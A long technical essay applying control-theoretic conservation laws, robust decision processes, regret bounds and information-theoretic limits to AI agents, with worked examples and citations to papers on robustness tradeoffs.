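*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the boundary between nearly any agent and its environment can plausibly be drawn in several places, and that the choice can change important quantities, including the optimal policy. This is a reason to state the boundary when claiming a conservation law. Once the boundary is fixed, the total of 100 is as exact as Bode's.

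### Agents that alter their own plant

The email assistant might be able to ask its owner, "Did you write this?" If it asks about a fraction q of the 200 requests, and the owner always answers correctly, it gets all of those right and half of the rest, for a total of 100 + 100q correct decisions. Each of its 200q questions therefore adds half a correct decision on average. For assistants that can ask, the conserved quantity is the number of correct decisions minus half the number of questions, so the tradeoff is between accuracy and the owner's time.

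Writing a tool has a similar effect. An agent that writes a script to check the digital signature on each message gains a sensor, but writing the script takes time, and the script may be wrong.

The remedy is to enlarge the plant so that asking questions, installing a sensor and writing a tool count as actions, each with a cost and a delay. The fixed part is then whatever the agent still cannot change, such as its permissions, its computing budget and the facts that the owner knows. A law for the larger plant covers every agent that stays within those permissions. If the agent can also grant itself new permissions, the author has not yet fixed a plant, and no floor can be derived.

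Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, sort agents by what they may change while running:

1. Nothing: the agent follows a fixed policy.
2. Its memory and internal parameters.
3. Its choice among given tools and strategies.
4. Its workflow, meaning how the parts of the system connect.
5. Its goals and the design of the controller itself.

They fix the library of tools before deployment, so an agent that writes new tools fits their scheme only if the library contains every program it could write. Adapting parameters and switching between strategies may each be safe alone but destabilise the loop together, so they derive limits on the speed of adaptation, the rate of switching and the length of delays. These limits are sufficient to keep a loop stable, but they don't set a performance bound that applies to all agents.

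The delay they emphasize matters when a controller uses tools. Suppose the cart's controller can consult a perfectly accurate tool whose answers arrive two steps late. The tool alone guarantees an error of at most 3 cm, while the immediate sensor, with its 0.2 cm error, guarantees at most 1.2 cm. The tool gives a better guarantee only if the sensor's error exceeds 2 cm.

### Kinds of disturbance

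The cart with measurements two steps old shows how much the disturbance class matters.

If each push can be anything up to 1 cm, the disturbances are **bounded perturbations**, and the floor is the 3 cm in the table. This class suits problems with an opponent, or a safety case, because the guarantee covers every sequence of such pushes.

If the disturbance is **random**, with each push 1 cm to the left or right on the toss of a fair coin, the best possible root-mean-square error is √3, about 1.7 cm. The error still reaches 3 cm on a quarter of all steps, so limiting the root-mean-square error does not rule out rare accidents.

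If the track has an unknown slope that moves the cart by the same amount at every step, the disturbance belongs to a set of possible environments. If the slope moves the cart 1 cm per step, the error is 1, 2, then 3 cm, after which it returns to zero and stays there because the controller has measured the slope and can cancel it. The long-run floor on the error disappears, although no push is smaller than before.

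Papers on language models in control loops often use random disturbances with a stated bound on their tail probability. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model slowly adjusts the targets of a fast conventional controller that keeps the machine stable. They treat the model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost data packet, and a hallucination (a plausible but wrong output) as an error δ whose size exceeds any given ε with probability at most β(ε). If the fast controller's commands change by at most L for each unit of error, the error disturbs the command by at most L·|δ|.

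They present the stability guarantee that follows as a design template, not a theorem, because each system has to supply its own β. Even with a good β, if errors above a dangerous size have probability 0.01 and the supervisor runs once a minute, the bound permits about 14 such errors a day.

### Anything a user may type

The fourth class is the most common in informal claims about language models, and the least useful. "Anything a user may type" sets no limit on length, cost, number of attempts or frequency. The consequences of leaving these unlimited depend on how the author measures failure.

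An average over all possible messages needs a probability for each message, but the class of messages doesn't specify these probabilities. Without them, there is no total to conserve, so there is no bound.

A worst-case bound over all messages is uninformative. For example, a user may type, "I have tossed a coin. Which side came up?" No agent can be right more than half the time on that message, so every agent's worst-case error rate is at least one half. Nothing an engineer does to the agent changes this bound, so it cannot express a tradeoff.

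Bode's bound also covers any disturbance, but it is still a meaningful limit because sensitivity is a ratio, and in a linear system that ratio does not depend on the disturbance's size. Language models are not linear, and text has no agreed measure of size with which to compute such a ratio.

The control papers do not close this gap. Eslami and Yu write a user's input as an intended signal plus a term for the ambiguity of language, then set that term to zero and leave it to future work. Du and Chan bound the model's error, but their model receives a context that can include natural-language instructions. A single β must hold for every such context, and a user who can write the context freely can search for one where it fails.

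An author can make the claim meaningful by limiting the class of disturbances, for example to a sample of logged conversations, to messages under 200 words from a stated list of attack methods, or to 1,000 attempts by an attacker who can see only the agent's answers. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99.995% in 10,000. With unlimited attempts it is 100% for every imperfect agent, so the bound is empty again.

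### Robust Markov decision processes

The class of disturbances that mathematicians have studied most closely for learning agents is a set of possible environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the standard problem. The designer has a set of candidate transition probabilities, for example all those consistent with a limited dataset. The designer picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the candidate that is worst for that policy. The designer's aim is to make this worst result as good as possible.

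One of his examples has two candidate environments. In both, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and returns to the start after visiting the resulting state. In one environment, the first action leads to a good state worth 1 and the second to a bad state worth 0. In the other, the outcomes are reversed.

A policy without memory takes the first action with some fixed probability x. It earns x per round in one environment and 1 − x in the other, so the two rewards sum to 1 for every such policy. This is a conservation law indexed by the candidate environment. A coin flip gives the best guarantee, which is one half per round.

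A policy with memory breaks the law. It flips a coin to choose in the first round, sees where that choice leads, and chooses correctly from then on. From the second round on, it earns 1 in both environments, so the sum is 2. Grand-Clément discounts later rewards, and with a factor of 0.9 per step his formulas give 2.37 for the best memoryless policy, 4.29 for the policy with memory and 4.74 for a policy that knows the environment from the start. The gap between the last two comes entirely from the first round.

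The memoryless case is realistic for language-model agents. If the harness starts each session with an empty context, the agent cannot use what it found out in the previous session, however capable the model is. Carrying over a file of notes between sessions would remove the tradeoff.

The escape also fails if the environment changes. Grand-Clément proves that when the adversary may choose new transition probabilities at every step, after seeing the current state, some memoryless policy is optimal. In the example, the agent's best guarantee is then one half per round, which it gets by flipping a coin. An agent can learn the structure of a company's database because that structure stays the same while the agent works. But past rounds may not help against an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

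Learning needs evidence as well as time. Suppose the two environments have the same transitions and differ only in which state gives a reward, and the agent never sees the rewards. Each round then adds exactly 1 to the total reward across the two environments, whether or not the policy has memory. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the candidate environments differ only in rewards and the policy sees only states and actions, memoryless policies can reach every combination of results that policies with memory can. An agent whose users have different preferences and never reveal them is in this position.

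### No long-run price of robustness

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, proved a general theorem for the learning escape. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary that picks one candidate environment before the start and keeps it. They measure success by the long-run average reward.

Let α(p) be the highest average reward per step that any policy could reach in environment p if it knew p. Regret over T steps is T·α(p) minus the total reward the policy collects. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step shrinks to zero. For instance, a regret of √T averages 0.1 per step over 100 steps and 0.001 per step over a million.

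By the theorem, a policy with sublinear expected regret in every candidate environment is robust-optimal, meaning that no policy has a better worst-case average. Its guaranteed average is the smallest α(p) among those environments.

No policy can average more than α(p) in environment p, so no policy can guarantee more than the smallest α(p). A policy with sublinear regret averages exactly α(p) in each environment, so its worst case is the smallest α(p), the most any policy can guarantee.

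The learner thus also reaches each environment's best long-run average. For this class, under these assumptions, robustness to more environments need not reduce long-run average performance in the environment the learner actually faces.

The guarantee can still fall when the set of environments grows. Suppose the two-action example includes every environment in which the first action succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.5, even a fully informed policy earns only 0.5 per round, so the guarantee drops to 0.5 from 1 with the original two candidates. The learner still earns 0.8 per round in the long run when p = 0.8. A coin-flipping policy has the same guarantee but earns 0.5 in every environment, so two policies with the same guarantee can perform very differently outside the worst case.

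Much earlier work on robust decision processes assumed rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the transitions at each state independently of the others. This makes computation manageable. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time. But rectangularity often adds environments that could not occur. Wang and Si give the example of patients whose responses at every stage of a disease depend on the same genetic factors, so the transitions at different stages cannot vary separately. Their theorem does not assume rectangularity.

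It does need a policy with sublinear regret to exist. Wang and Si show that one exists if every candidate is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can always travel back and forth among some group of states and eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever it does. They construct the policy by restarting an existing learning algorithm, whose regret is very probably below about √T·log T, in periods that double in length.

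### The price in early performance

A finite total loss does not change a long-run average, and some infinite losses don't either. Wang and Si show this with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0 and 1. A policy can take the zero-reward action on a share of steps that shrinks to zero and still average 1 in the long run, even though its total loss grows without limit.

The transient value is the sum over time of the reward minus the guaranteed average α* (the smallest α(p)), in the worst environment. A learner with √T regret can fall behind by an amount that grows like √T, because it has to keep exploring in case it has misjudged the environment, and in the worst environment exploring only loses reward.

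Their hybrid policy avoids most of this expense. It works in periods of 2, 4, 8, … steps, and in each period it does the following:

1. It follows the policy that is best for the worst-case environment.
2. It compares the transitions it sees with those that the worst-case environment would produce. The comparison is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a mixture of alternative environments explains the data.
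3. If the ratio passes a threshold, it switches to a learning algorithm until the period ends. Otherwise it carries on.

The threshold is stricter in each new period. In period j, which lasts 2^j steps, the probability of a false alarm is at most 2^(−ζj), where the designer chooses ζ greater than 1. A false alarm loses at most the reward of the period, so the expected loss is at most 2^(−(ζ−1)j). With ζ = 2, these bounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the total expected loss over all time is at most 1.

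The other part of the loss depends on the span, the difference in long-term value between the best and the worst state to be in. Wang and Si prove that the transient value is at least

−(2^ζ / (2^ζ − 1)) · span − 1 / (2^(ζ−1) − 1).

For a span of 5 this allows a total loss of at most 7.7 when ζ = 2, 6.0 when ζ = 3 and 5.2 when ζ = 5, however long the agent runs. A learner whose loss grew as √T would have lost 1,000 after a million steps. But a larger ζ also raises the bound on the time needed to detect a better environment, roughly in proportion. That bound depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, so stricter tests raise it fairly little.

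The theorem assumes that only one candidate is worst. It also assumes either that every other candidate behaves visibly differently under the worst-case policy or that this policy keeps visiting every state.

Under the second condition, the hybrid policy can fail to detect that it is in a better environment. For example, an agent moves between two rooms and earns 1 for each step in the upper room and 0 in the lower. It always falls back from the upper room after one step. To get up from the lower room, it can use a ladder, which works half the time, or a lift, which never works in the worst-case environment and always works in the other candidate. The worst-case policy uses the ladder and earns 1/3 per step. The ladder gives identical data in both environments, so the hybrid policy never tries the lift except after a false alarm. When the lift works, the hybrid policy therefore still earns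 only its guaranteed 1/3, while a policy with sublinear regret in both environments would reach 1/2.

A single ride would show whether the lift works, and would lose 1/3 of a reward if it is broken. With a continuous range of candidates, one trial is not enough. Wang and Si point to a classical result for choices between uncertain options, in which the loss from exploration must grow at least logarithmically with time. Bounding the early loss in the worst environment is therefore a different goal from achieving the best average in every environment, and a claim about robustness should specify which one it concerns.

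The hybrid policy also has to know the worst-case environment before it starts, which may be hard to compute. A pure learner does not.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can escape the tradeoff by learning only if it can choose more than once. Wang and Si change the two-action example so that the agent chooses once. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 at every step. Which action leads to which state differs between the two candidate environments. If the policy takes the first action with probability x, its long-run average reward is x in one environment and 1 − x in the other. The sum is 1 for every policy, with or without memory, because the agent can't learn which environment it is in until after it has chosen. In at least one environment, the policy therefore loses half or more of the reward per step.

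This law also held for memoryless policies in the repeated game, and for the first round of any policy. A language-model agent is in the repeated game when it can rerun a failed test, but it has only one choice when it deletes the only copy of a file or sends a confidential email to the wrong address.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the one-choice problem "Heaven or Hell" and solve it by changing the plant. Their agent may ask a mentor, who demonstrates the action he or she would take in the current state. In the example above, one question is enough. They prove a much more general result for environments with infinitely many states, where the agent never sees the same state twice and nobody resets it after a mistake. Their algorithm's regret and number of questions are both sublinear, so the agent needs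 help less and less often.

The result depends on three features of the enlarged plant. First, regret is measured against the mentor, not the best possible policy, so a mediocre mentor gives a mediocre guarantee. (Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier result by Kosoy, for finitely many states, in which an agent can outdo a mentor who never acts unsafely and sometimes acts optimally.) Second, the agent must be able to recognize unfamiliar states. Third, what it learns in one state must carry over to similar ones.

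The guarantee can be slow to take effect. Plaut and colleagues give a regret bound that grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. To halve the bound on average regret per step, the agent must run 16 times as long when states have one dimension and about four million times as long when they have ten.

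## Find what plays the part of frequency

For an AI agent, the index is usually the hardest part to identify. Frequency works as the index in Bode's integral because its entries are separate, its measure is fixed in advance, and the controller cannot change its total. Any substitute needs all three properties.

### Why frequency works

A linear time-invariant loop preserves the frequency of a sine wave, so a disturbance at 5 rad/s changes the output only at 5 rad/s. If effects spread from one frequency to another, an engineer could not assign each gain or loss to a single entry in the total.

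Some real controllers spread one frequency into several. Suppose a digital controller ignores every second measurement. A constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 then reaches it as 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant ½ plus an alternating signal of size ½, so one frequency has become two. Seron and colleagues show that when a digital controller runs a continuous plant, one sine wave at the input produces infinitely many at the output, with frequencies that differ from the input's by multiples of the sampling frequency. At ten samples a second, a 1 Hz disturbance also produces output at other frequencies, including 9, 11, 19 and 21 Hz. For a discrete-time plant with a zero outside the unit circle, they prove that a controller whose settings vary periodically is subject to the same integral constraint as one with constant settings. However, the constraint covers only the part of the response that stays at the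 disturbance's frequency.

The measure determines how much each part of the index counts. In Bode's integral every rad/s counts equally, so the earlier example of a tenfold reduction up to 10 rad/s has an area of 23 on each side. On a logarithmic frequency axis, the suppression between 1 and 10 rad/s has an area of 5.3, and the amplification between 10 and 100 rad/s has an area of 0.6. Someone who chose the axis after seeing the results could make the same loop appear to suppress more than it amplifies. The right measure also depends on the quantity. For T, which carries sensor noise to the output, Seron and colleagues weight the logarithm by 1/ω². The weighted integral is then zero for a stable loop with two integrators, no delay and no zeros in the right half-plane.

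The last property is a total that the controller cannot change. The loop k/(s + 1) has separate frequencies and a fixed measure, but its total is −πk/2, which the designer can change by choosing k.

### Signals and moments in time

The simplest substitute for frequency is a list of disturbances, such as a steady push, a single kick and a periodic push. *Effects of Delays, Poles, and Zeros on Time Domain Waterbed Tradeoffs* (2017) shows that removing the lasting error after a steady push doubles the response to periodic ones.

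The cart with measurements two steps old shows why. The simplest controller that achieves the best guarantee, an error of at most 3 cm, cancels each push as soon as it can, so a steady push of 1 cm per step leaves the cart permanently 3 cm off centre. Suppose the designer instead uses a controller that brings the cart to rest at zero under that push. If the last three pushes had been −1 instead of +1, the controller would not yet have measured any of them, so it would have acted the same way and the cart would be 6 cm lower, at −6 cm. This controller therefore can't guarantee an error below 6 cm, twice the original 3 cm.

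The argument works for any causal controller, linear or not. If the cart settles at c under the steady push, the changed pushes take it to c − 6, so the lasting error and the worst error add up to at least 6 cm. For every point on this line from (3, 3) to (0, 6), some controller reaches it. A controller that reaches (0, 6) responds to each push with an opposite move twice as large, then reverses the excess three steps later. Pushes that change direction every three steps then swing the cart 6 cm each way.

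This is a proved frontier between two measures of performance, but signals are still a poor index to use in place of frequency. They are not separate entries, because a back-and-forth push is a steady push that changes direction, and there is no natural way to count all possible signals.

Moments in time do better if the input stays the same. Suppose that a stable linear loop, whose controller acts only on the error, receives a command to move its output by one unit. Let e(t) be the error t seconds later. Seron and colleagues show that if the plant has a real unstable pole at p, then

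∫₀^∞ e^(−pt) · e(t) dt = 0,

where the first e is the base of natural logarithms. The integral is the Laplace transform of the error at p, which equals S(p)/p, and S is zero at an unstable pole. Each moment is a separate entry, the plant fixes the weight e^(−pt), and the total is zero for every controller in the class. Since the error starts out positive, it must later become negative, so the output overshoots. If the plant also has a right-half-plane zero at q, with q larger than p, the overshoot is at least p/(q − p). For the X-29, with a pole at 6 rad/s and a zero at 26, this gives 30%.

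A zero at q gives a similar law for the output. If q is 1 rad/s, a loop that settles to within 5% in three seconds must first move backwards by at least 5% of the command. The minimum rises to 55% for settling in one second and 146% for settling in half a second.

### Possible futures

An agent that acts over time does not know which of many futures it is in. Suppose a predictor guesses each bit of a sequence before seeing it. With two bits there are four possible futures, and three simple predictors make the following mistakes.

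| Sequence | Always guess 1 | Guess 1, then copy the last bit | Toss a coin each time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every predictor makes a total of 4 mistakes across the four two-bit sequences. Whatever bits it has seen, the next bit is 1 in half of the sequences that remain possible and 0 in the other half, so each guess is wrong in half of them. That makes two mistakes at each of the two positions. For sequences of length n, the total is n·2ⁿ/2, an average error rate of one half.

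Thomas Cover proved a converse in 1965, which Rakhlin and Sridharan explain in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (2016). The designer chooses an expected number of mistakes to allow on each sequence of n bits. If changing one bit of a sequence never changes this number by more than 1, and the numbers for all 2ⁿ sequences add up to n·2ⁿ/2, then some predictor makes exactly the allowed expected number of mistakes on every sequence.

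For length 2, the designer could allow half a mistake on each of 11 and 00, and one and a half on each of 10 and 01. This profile adds up to 4 and meets the condition. The designer finds the predictor by comparing the average allowance after each possible next bit. At the start, both bits leave an average of 1, so the predictor tosses a coin. After a 1, the allowance is 0.5 if the next bit is 1 and 1.5 if it is 0, so the predictor guesses 1 with certainty. Allowing no mistakes on 11 and 00 and two on each of the others also adds up to 4, but it breaks the condition, and no predictor can achieve it because no first guess is right for both 11 and 00.

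Possible futures have all three properties because exactly one future happens, each counts once, and no predictor can change the total. The no-free-lunch theorems count all possible problems in the same way.

This exact law barely limits useful prediction, because real sequences are not equally likely. Among sequences of 100 bits, only about one in 13,000 has at most 30 or at least 70 ones. If a predictor could make no mistakes on these, its average error rate on the rest would have to rise only from 50% to 50.004%. The increase is small because it is spread over so many sequences, much as a loop with unlimited bandwidth can spread its amplification over many frequencies. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe an achievable version of this, a predictor whose error rate on every sequence of length n is at most the share of the rarer bit plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. On a long sequence with 30%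 ones, it is wrong about 30% of the time.

A predictor can also do nearly as well as the best of N given predictors on every sequence. The extra error rate grows only like √(log N / n), so going from a thousand predictors to a million raises it by about 41%. Predictors can exploit other kinds of structure too. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives algorithms that make few mistakes on highly repetitive sequences. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs that reportedly guessed people's choices in a coin-matching game more than half the time, because people are bad at choosing randomly.

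The law becomes even less informative with more symbols. For k possible symbols, the average error rate over all sequences is 1 − 1/k. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore has an average error rate of 99.998% over all token sequences, whether it is trained or has random weights.

### Output strings

A language model assigns a probability to every string it could write in answer to a prompt, and these probabilities add up to 1. If training makes some answers more likely, others must become less likely.

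The probabilities of all finite strings can sum to less than 1 if the model might never stop writing. Suppose a model that is still writing at step n stops there with probability 1/n, starting at n = 2. The chance that it is still writing after step N is 1/N, which shrinks to zero, so the finite strings have a total probability of 1. If it stops with probability 1/n² instead, it has a one-half chance of writing forever, and the finite strings have a total probability of only one half. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model tight when the chance of an infinite string is zero, and proves that a model is tight whenever its stopping probabilities, each taken given that it has not yet stopped, add up to infinity. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular families of language models are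 tight. In practice, a length limit also forces every answer to end.

The probabilities of all strings sum to exactly 1, so strings are a valid index. But this law does not determine which strings gain or lose probability. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.05 and training lowers this to 0.01. The missing 0.04 can go to good answers, bad ones or nonsense, and the total is still 1. The probability for a better answer can also come from strings that nobody needs, and there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. The constraint matters only when the model already puts nearly all its probability on answers that people want. For example, if a question has only two sensible answers, yes and no, and the model rarely says anything else, making one more likely makes the other less likely.

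Editing a model to stop it from reciting memorised text can shift probability to other outputs. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edited model that ended its output immediately when it took the most likely token at each step. A search that kept the five best partial texts at each step still recovered the memorised passage word for word. After another edit, a model wrote dots at all twenty positions. The researchers picked severe cases, so these examples do not show how often such failures occur.

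The sum rule cannot explain the reported changes in the model's answers in other contexts, because the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1 separately. Prompts are linked only through the weights they share, and a law about that link would need its own proof.

### Perturbation types

An image classifier may have to withstand tiny changes to every pixel, large changes to a few pixels, or a slight rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that robustness to one type of change can exclude robustness to another. In their example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label, say, 95% of the time. Many weak features each lean slightly towards the label and are reliable only when summed.

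Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One adversary may change every feature by up to 0.06 (an ℓ∞ attack). Another may change any features as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most 2 (an ℓ1 attack).

| Classifier | Error under the ℓ∞ attack | Error under the ℓ1 attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 5% | 100% | 105% |
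| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

No classifier can bring the sum below 100%. If the ℓ∞ adversary lowers every weak feature of a +1 example by 0.06, those features look exactly like a −1 example's, while the strong feature still looks like +1. If the ℓ1 adversary reverses the strong feature of a −1 example, the result has the same distribution as the first perturbed example but the opposite label. Any answer a classifier gives is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. The same argument with the labels swapped completes the proof.

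The two attack types therefore act as a two-entry index, but only for these data and attack sizes. Tramèr and Boneh found other settings of the same model in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks, and they caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data. On real images, models trained against several types at once usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than models trained against each type alone. Their worst result was 52% accuracy on handwritten digits against three types of attack. It came partly from a training failure in which the model learned to make the training attacks miss its weaknesses, so that part of the loss is not evidence of a limit.

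*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that if two classes lie on concentric spheres, no single boundary between them is optimal for every way of measuring the size of a change. This result doesn't rule out a boundary that is good enough under every measure.

The list of types is also hard to complete, because attacks can be combined. Tramèr and Boneh prove that against linear classifiers in a version of their model, an adversary who combines a little pixel noise with a little rotation does more damage than one who must choose between them. Types can overlap, too. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) shows that for piecewise-linear classifiers, resistance to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks gives some resistance to the types in between. Listing those types separately would count the same robustness several times.

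### Tasks and prompts

Most informal tradeoff claims about language models use tasks or prompts as the index. The claim is that a fix that improves the answers to some prompts must make the answers to others worse.

One set of weights answers all prompts, so prompts are not separate entries. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists more factual errors, more self-contradiction and shorter answers among the suspected side effects of an intervention. Such effects are a reason to test widely after any change, but they can also be improvements. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to repeat wrong answers already in their context, which lowered performance by 38 to 40%. Training with deliberately inserted errors improved results in bad contexts by 43 to 60% over standard training on tasks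 with checkable answers. No theorem requires an equal loss on other prompts, since a skill learned on one can help with another.

People also disagree on how to count prompts. Suppose a change raises accuracy by 10 points on 100 arithmetic questions and lowers it by 10 points on 100 history questions. The average change is zero, which looks like conservation. If the test also includes a paraphrase of every arithmetic question, and accuracy on the paraphrases rises by 10 points too, the average change becomes a gain of 3.3 points, although the model is the same.

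*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports the effect of editing one layer of a language model on 357 reworded questions. The average score was only 0.045. Among the reworded questions that the model still got right, the score was 0.375 where the new wording had weakened its preference for the right answer and −0.400 where the new wording had strengthened that preference. The average is close to zero largely because the sample contained similar numbers of both kinds of question, 154 and 160.

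A total over prompts also varies between models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested 17 models from early 2025 or before on school-level reasoning problems and altered versions of them. Adding an instruction labelled "Forced Correct" to the prompt lowered accuracy on the original problems by about 3 points on average and raised it on the altered ones by about 2. These average changes nearly cancel, as they would under a conservation law, but the changes for individual models do not follow that pattern.

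| Model | Change on original problems | Change on altered problems | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | −1.8 | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with step-by-step reasoning | +1.8 | +7.0 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | −5.3 | +5.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning | −17.5 | +5.3 | −12.3 |

One problem is worth about 1.8 points, so the smallest changes may be noise. But the sums range from −12.3 to +10.5, and one model in the table improved on both sets.

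Prompts can form an index if the agent cannot tell them apart. For the email assistant that receives identical text from its owner and from strangers, the index has two entries, owner and stranger, and the total is exactly 100 correct decisions out of 200. Actions can serve as the index in a bandit, a problem of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. An author who suspects a law over prompts should look for cases that give the agent the same information but require different answers.

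## Prove the limit for every policy: a feedback loop and a bandit

A proof that covers every policy has to start from something no policy can do. In a feedback loop, no causal policy can react to a disturbance before it arrives. In a bandit, no policy observes the reward of an option it did not take. Each fact leads to a bound that holds even for policies nobody has trained yet.

### A cart on a hilltop

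Put the cart of the earlier examples on the crest of a hill, where its displacement from the top doubles at every step unless something pushes it back:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + e(t), with e(t) = u(t) + w(t).

Here u is the controller's command, w is a random push drawn independently at each step with standard deviation s, and e is the total push on the cart. The sensitivity is the size of e relative to w.

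Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, call e the error signal and bound its size for any linear plant. The plant enters the bound through its eigenvalues, the factors by which the components of its state grow or shrink at each step when nothing pushes. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is above 1. For independent, normally distributed disturbances, the long-run result is

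root-mean-square error ≥ s × (product of the magnitudes of the unstable eigenvalues).

The cart has one eigenvalue, 2, so its floor is 2s. A plant with eigenvalues 2 and 3 has a floor of 6s, and a plant with no unstable eigenvalues has a floor of s.

The lower bound holds for any causal controller that keeps the mean square of the state bounded, whether the controller is linear or nonlinear, fixed or still learning, deterministic or randomized. Fang and Zhu point out that a neural network controller is also a causal function of the measurements, so its architecture and training do not change the bound.

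### Entropy

The proof measures unpredictability with differential entropy. For a random quantity with probability density p, the entropy in bits is h = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx. A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width 8 has an entropy of 3 bits, and 2³ = 8 recovers the width. For any other distribution, 2^h acts as an effective width. A normal distribution with standard deviation s has an effective width of √(2πe)·s, or about 4.13s, where e here is the base of natural logarithms.

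The proof uses three properties of entropy:

- Adding a known number to a random quantity leaves its entropy unchanged.
- Learning something related to the quantity lowers its entropy on average or leaves it the same. The reduction is the mutual information between the two.
- Among all distributions with the same root-mean-square value, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. A quantity with entropy h therefore has a root-mean-square value of at least 2^h/4.13.

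### The proof

The command u(t) depends on measurements, which depend on the starting state and the disturbances before time t. Given this past, u(t) is a fixed number, and e(t) is w(t) shifted by that number. The entropy of e(t) given the past therefore equals the entropy of w(t) given the past disturbances, and no choice of u can lower it.

The entropy of e(t) exceeds its entropy given the past by the mutual information between e(t) and the past, which is never negative. By the third property, the root-mean-square error is therefore at least 2^h/4.13, where h is the entropy of the newest disturbance given the earlier ones. For independent normal disturbances, this bound equals s. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, prove this bound for nonlinear plants too, at every step, provided the loop as a whole responds at least one step late.

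An unstable plant adds to the floor because stabilising it forces the error to carry information about the past. Unrolling the cart's equation gives

x(0) = x(t)/2^t − [e(0)/2 + e(1)/4 + … + e(t−1)/2^t].

If the controller keeps x(t) bounded, the bound on x(t)/2^t halves at each step, so a record of the pushes determines the cart's starting position to one more binary digit each time. The pushes must therefore carry, on average, at least one new bit per step about that position, and each extra bit of entropy doubles the effective width. In general, an unstable eigenvalue λ adds log₂|λ| bits. Fang and Zhu take the general form of this step from a 2007 paper by Martins, Dahleh and Doyle.

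The same lower bound applies to sensors. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no controller can keep the state bounded in mean square unless the measurements provide at least Σ log₂|λ| bits per step about the unstable part of the state. This holds for nonlinear sensors and any noise distribution. For example, a sensor that reports only which side of the hilltop the cart is on provides at most one bit per step, so no controller could use it to stabilise a plant whose eigenvalue is 3, which needs 1.58 bits. Meeting the bound is not always enough, and Li and colleagues need an extra margin when the remaining uncertainty about the state is not normally distributed.

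### Checking the floor without entropy

For the cart, a little algebra gives the same number. Since (3x + 2u)² is never negative, any x and u satisfy

u² ≥ 3x² − 3(2x + u)².

The next displacement is 2x + u + w, and w is independent of x and u, so the next mean-square displacement exceeds the mean of (2x + u)² by exactly s². The mean of u² at each step is therefore at least 3s² plus three times the drop in mean-square displacement during that step. If the displacement stays bounded, these drops average to zero over a long run, so the mean of u² is at least 3s². The independent push w adds s², so the mean of e² is at least 4s² and the root mean square of e is at least 2s.

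Equality requires 3x + 2u = 0, or u = −1.5x. This simple controller reaches the floor, and no learned policy can do better.

| Controller | Root-mean-square total push | Root-mean-square displacement |
|---|---|---|
| u = −2x | 2.24s | 1.00s |
| u = −1.75x | 2.07s | 1.03s |
| u = −1.5x | 2.00s | 1.15s |
| u = −1.2x | 2.24s | 1.67s |

With u = −1.5x, the sensitivity is 2 at every frequency, which evenly spreads the total that Bode's discrete-time integral requires for this eigenvalue.

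The last column shows that the floor of 2s applies only to the push. The displacement has its own floor, s, which the controller u = −2x reaches with a larger push. Fang and Zhu's bound on a plant's output depends on the zeros outside the unit circle instead of the unstable eigenvalues, and the cart has no such zeros. As the gain rises from 1.5 to 2, the displacement shrinks and the push grows. The standard theory of linear-quadratic control shows that no policy, linear or not, can improve on these gains in both push and displacement.

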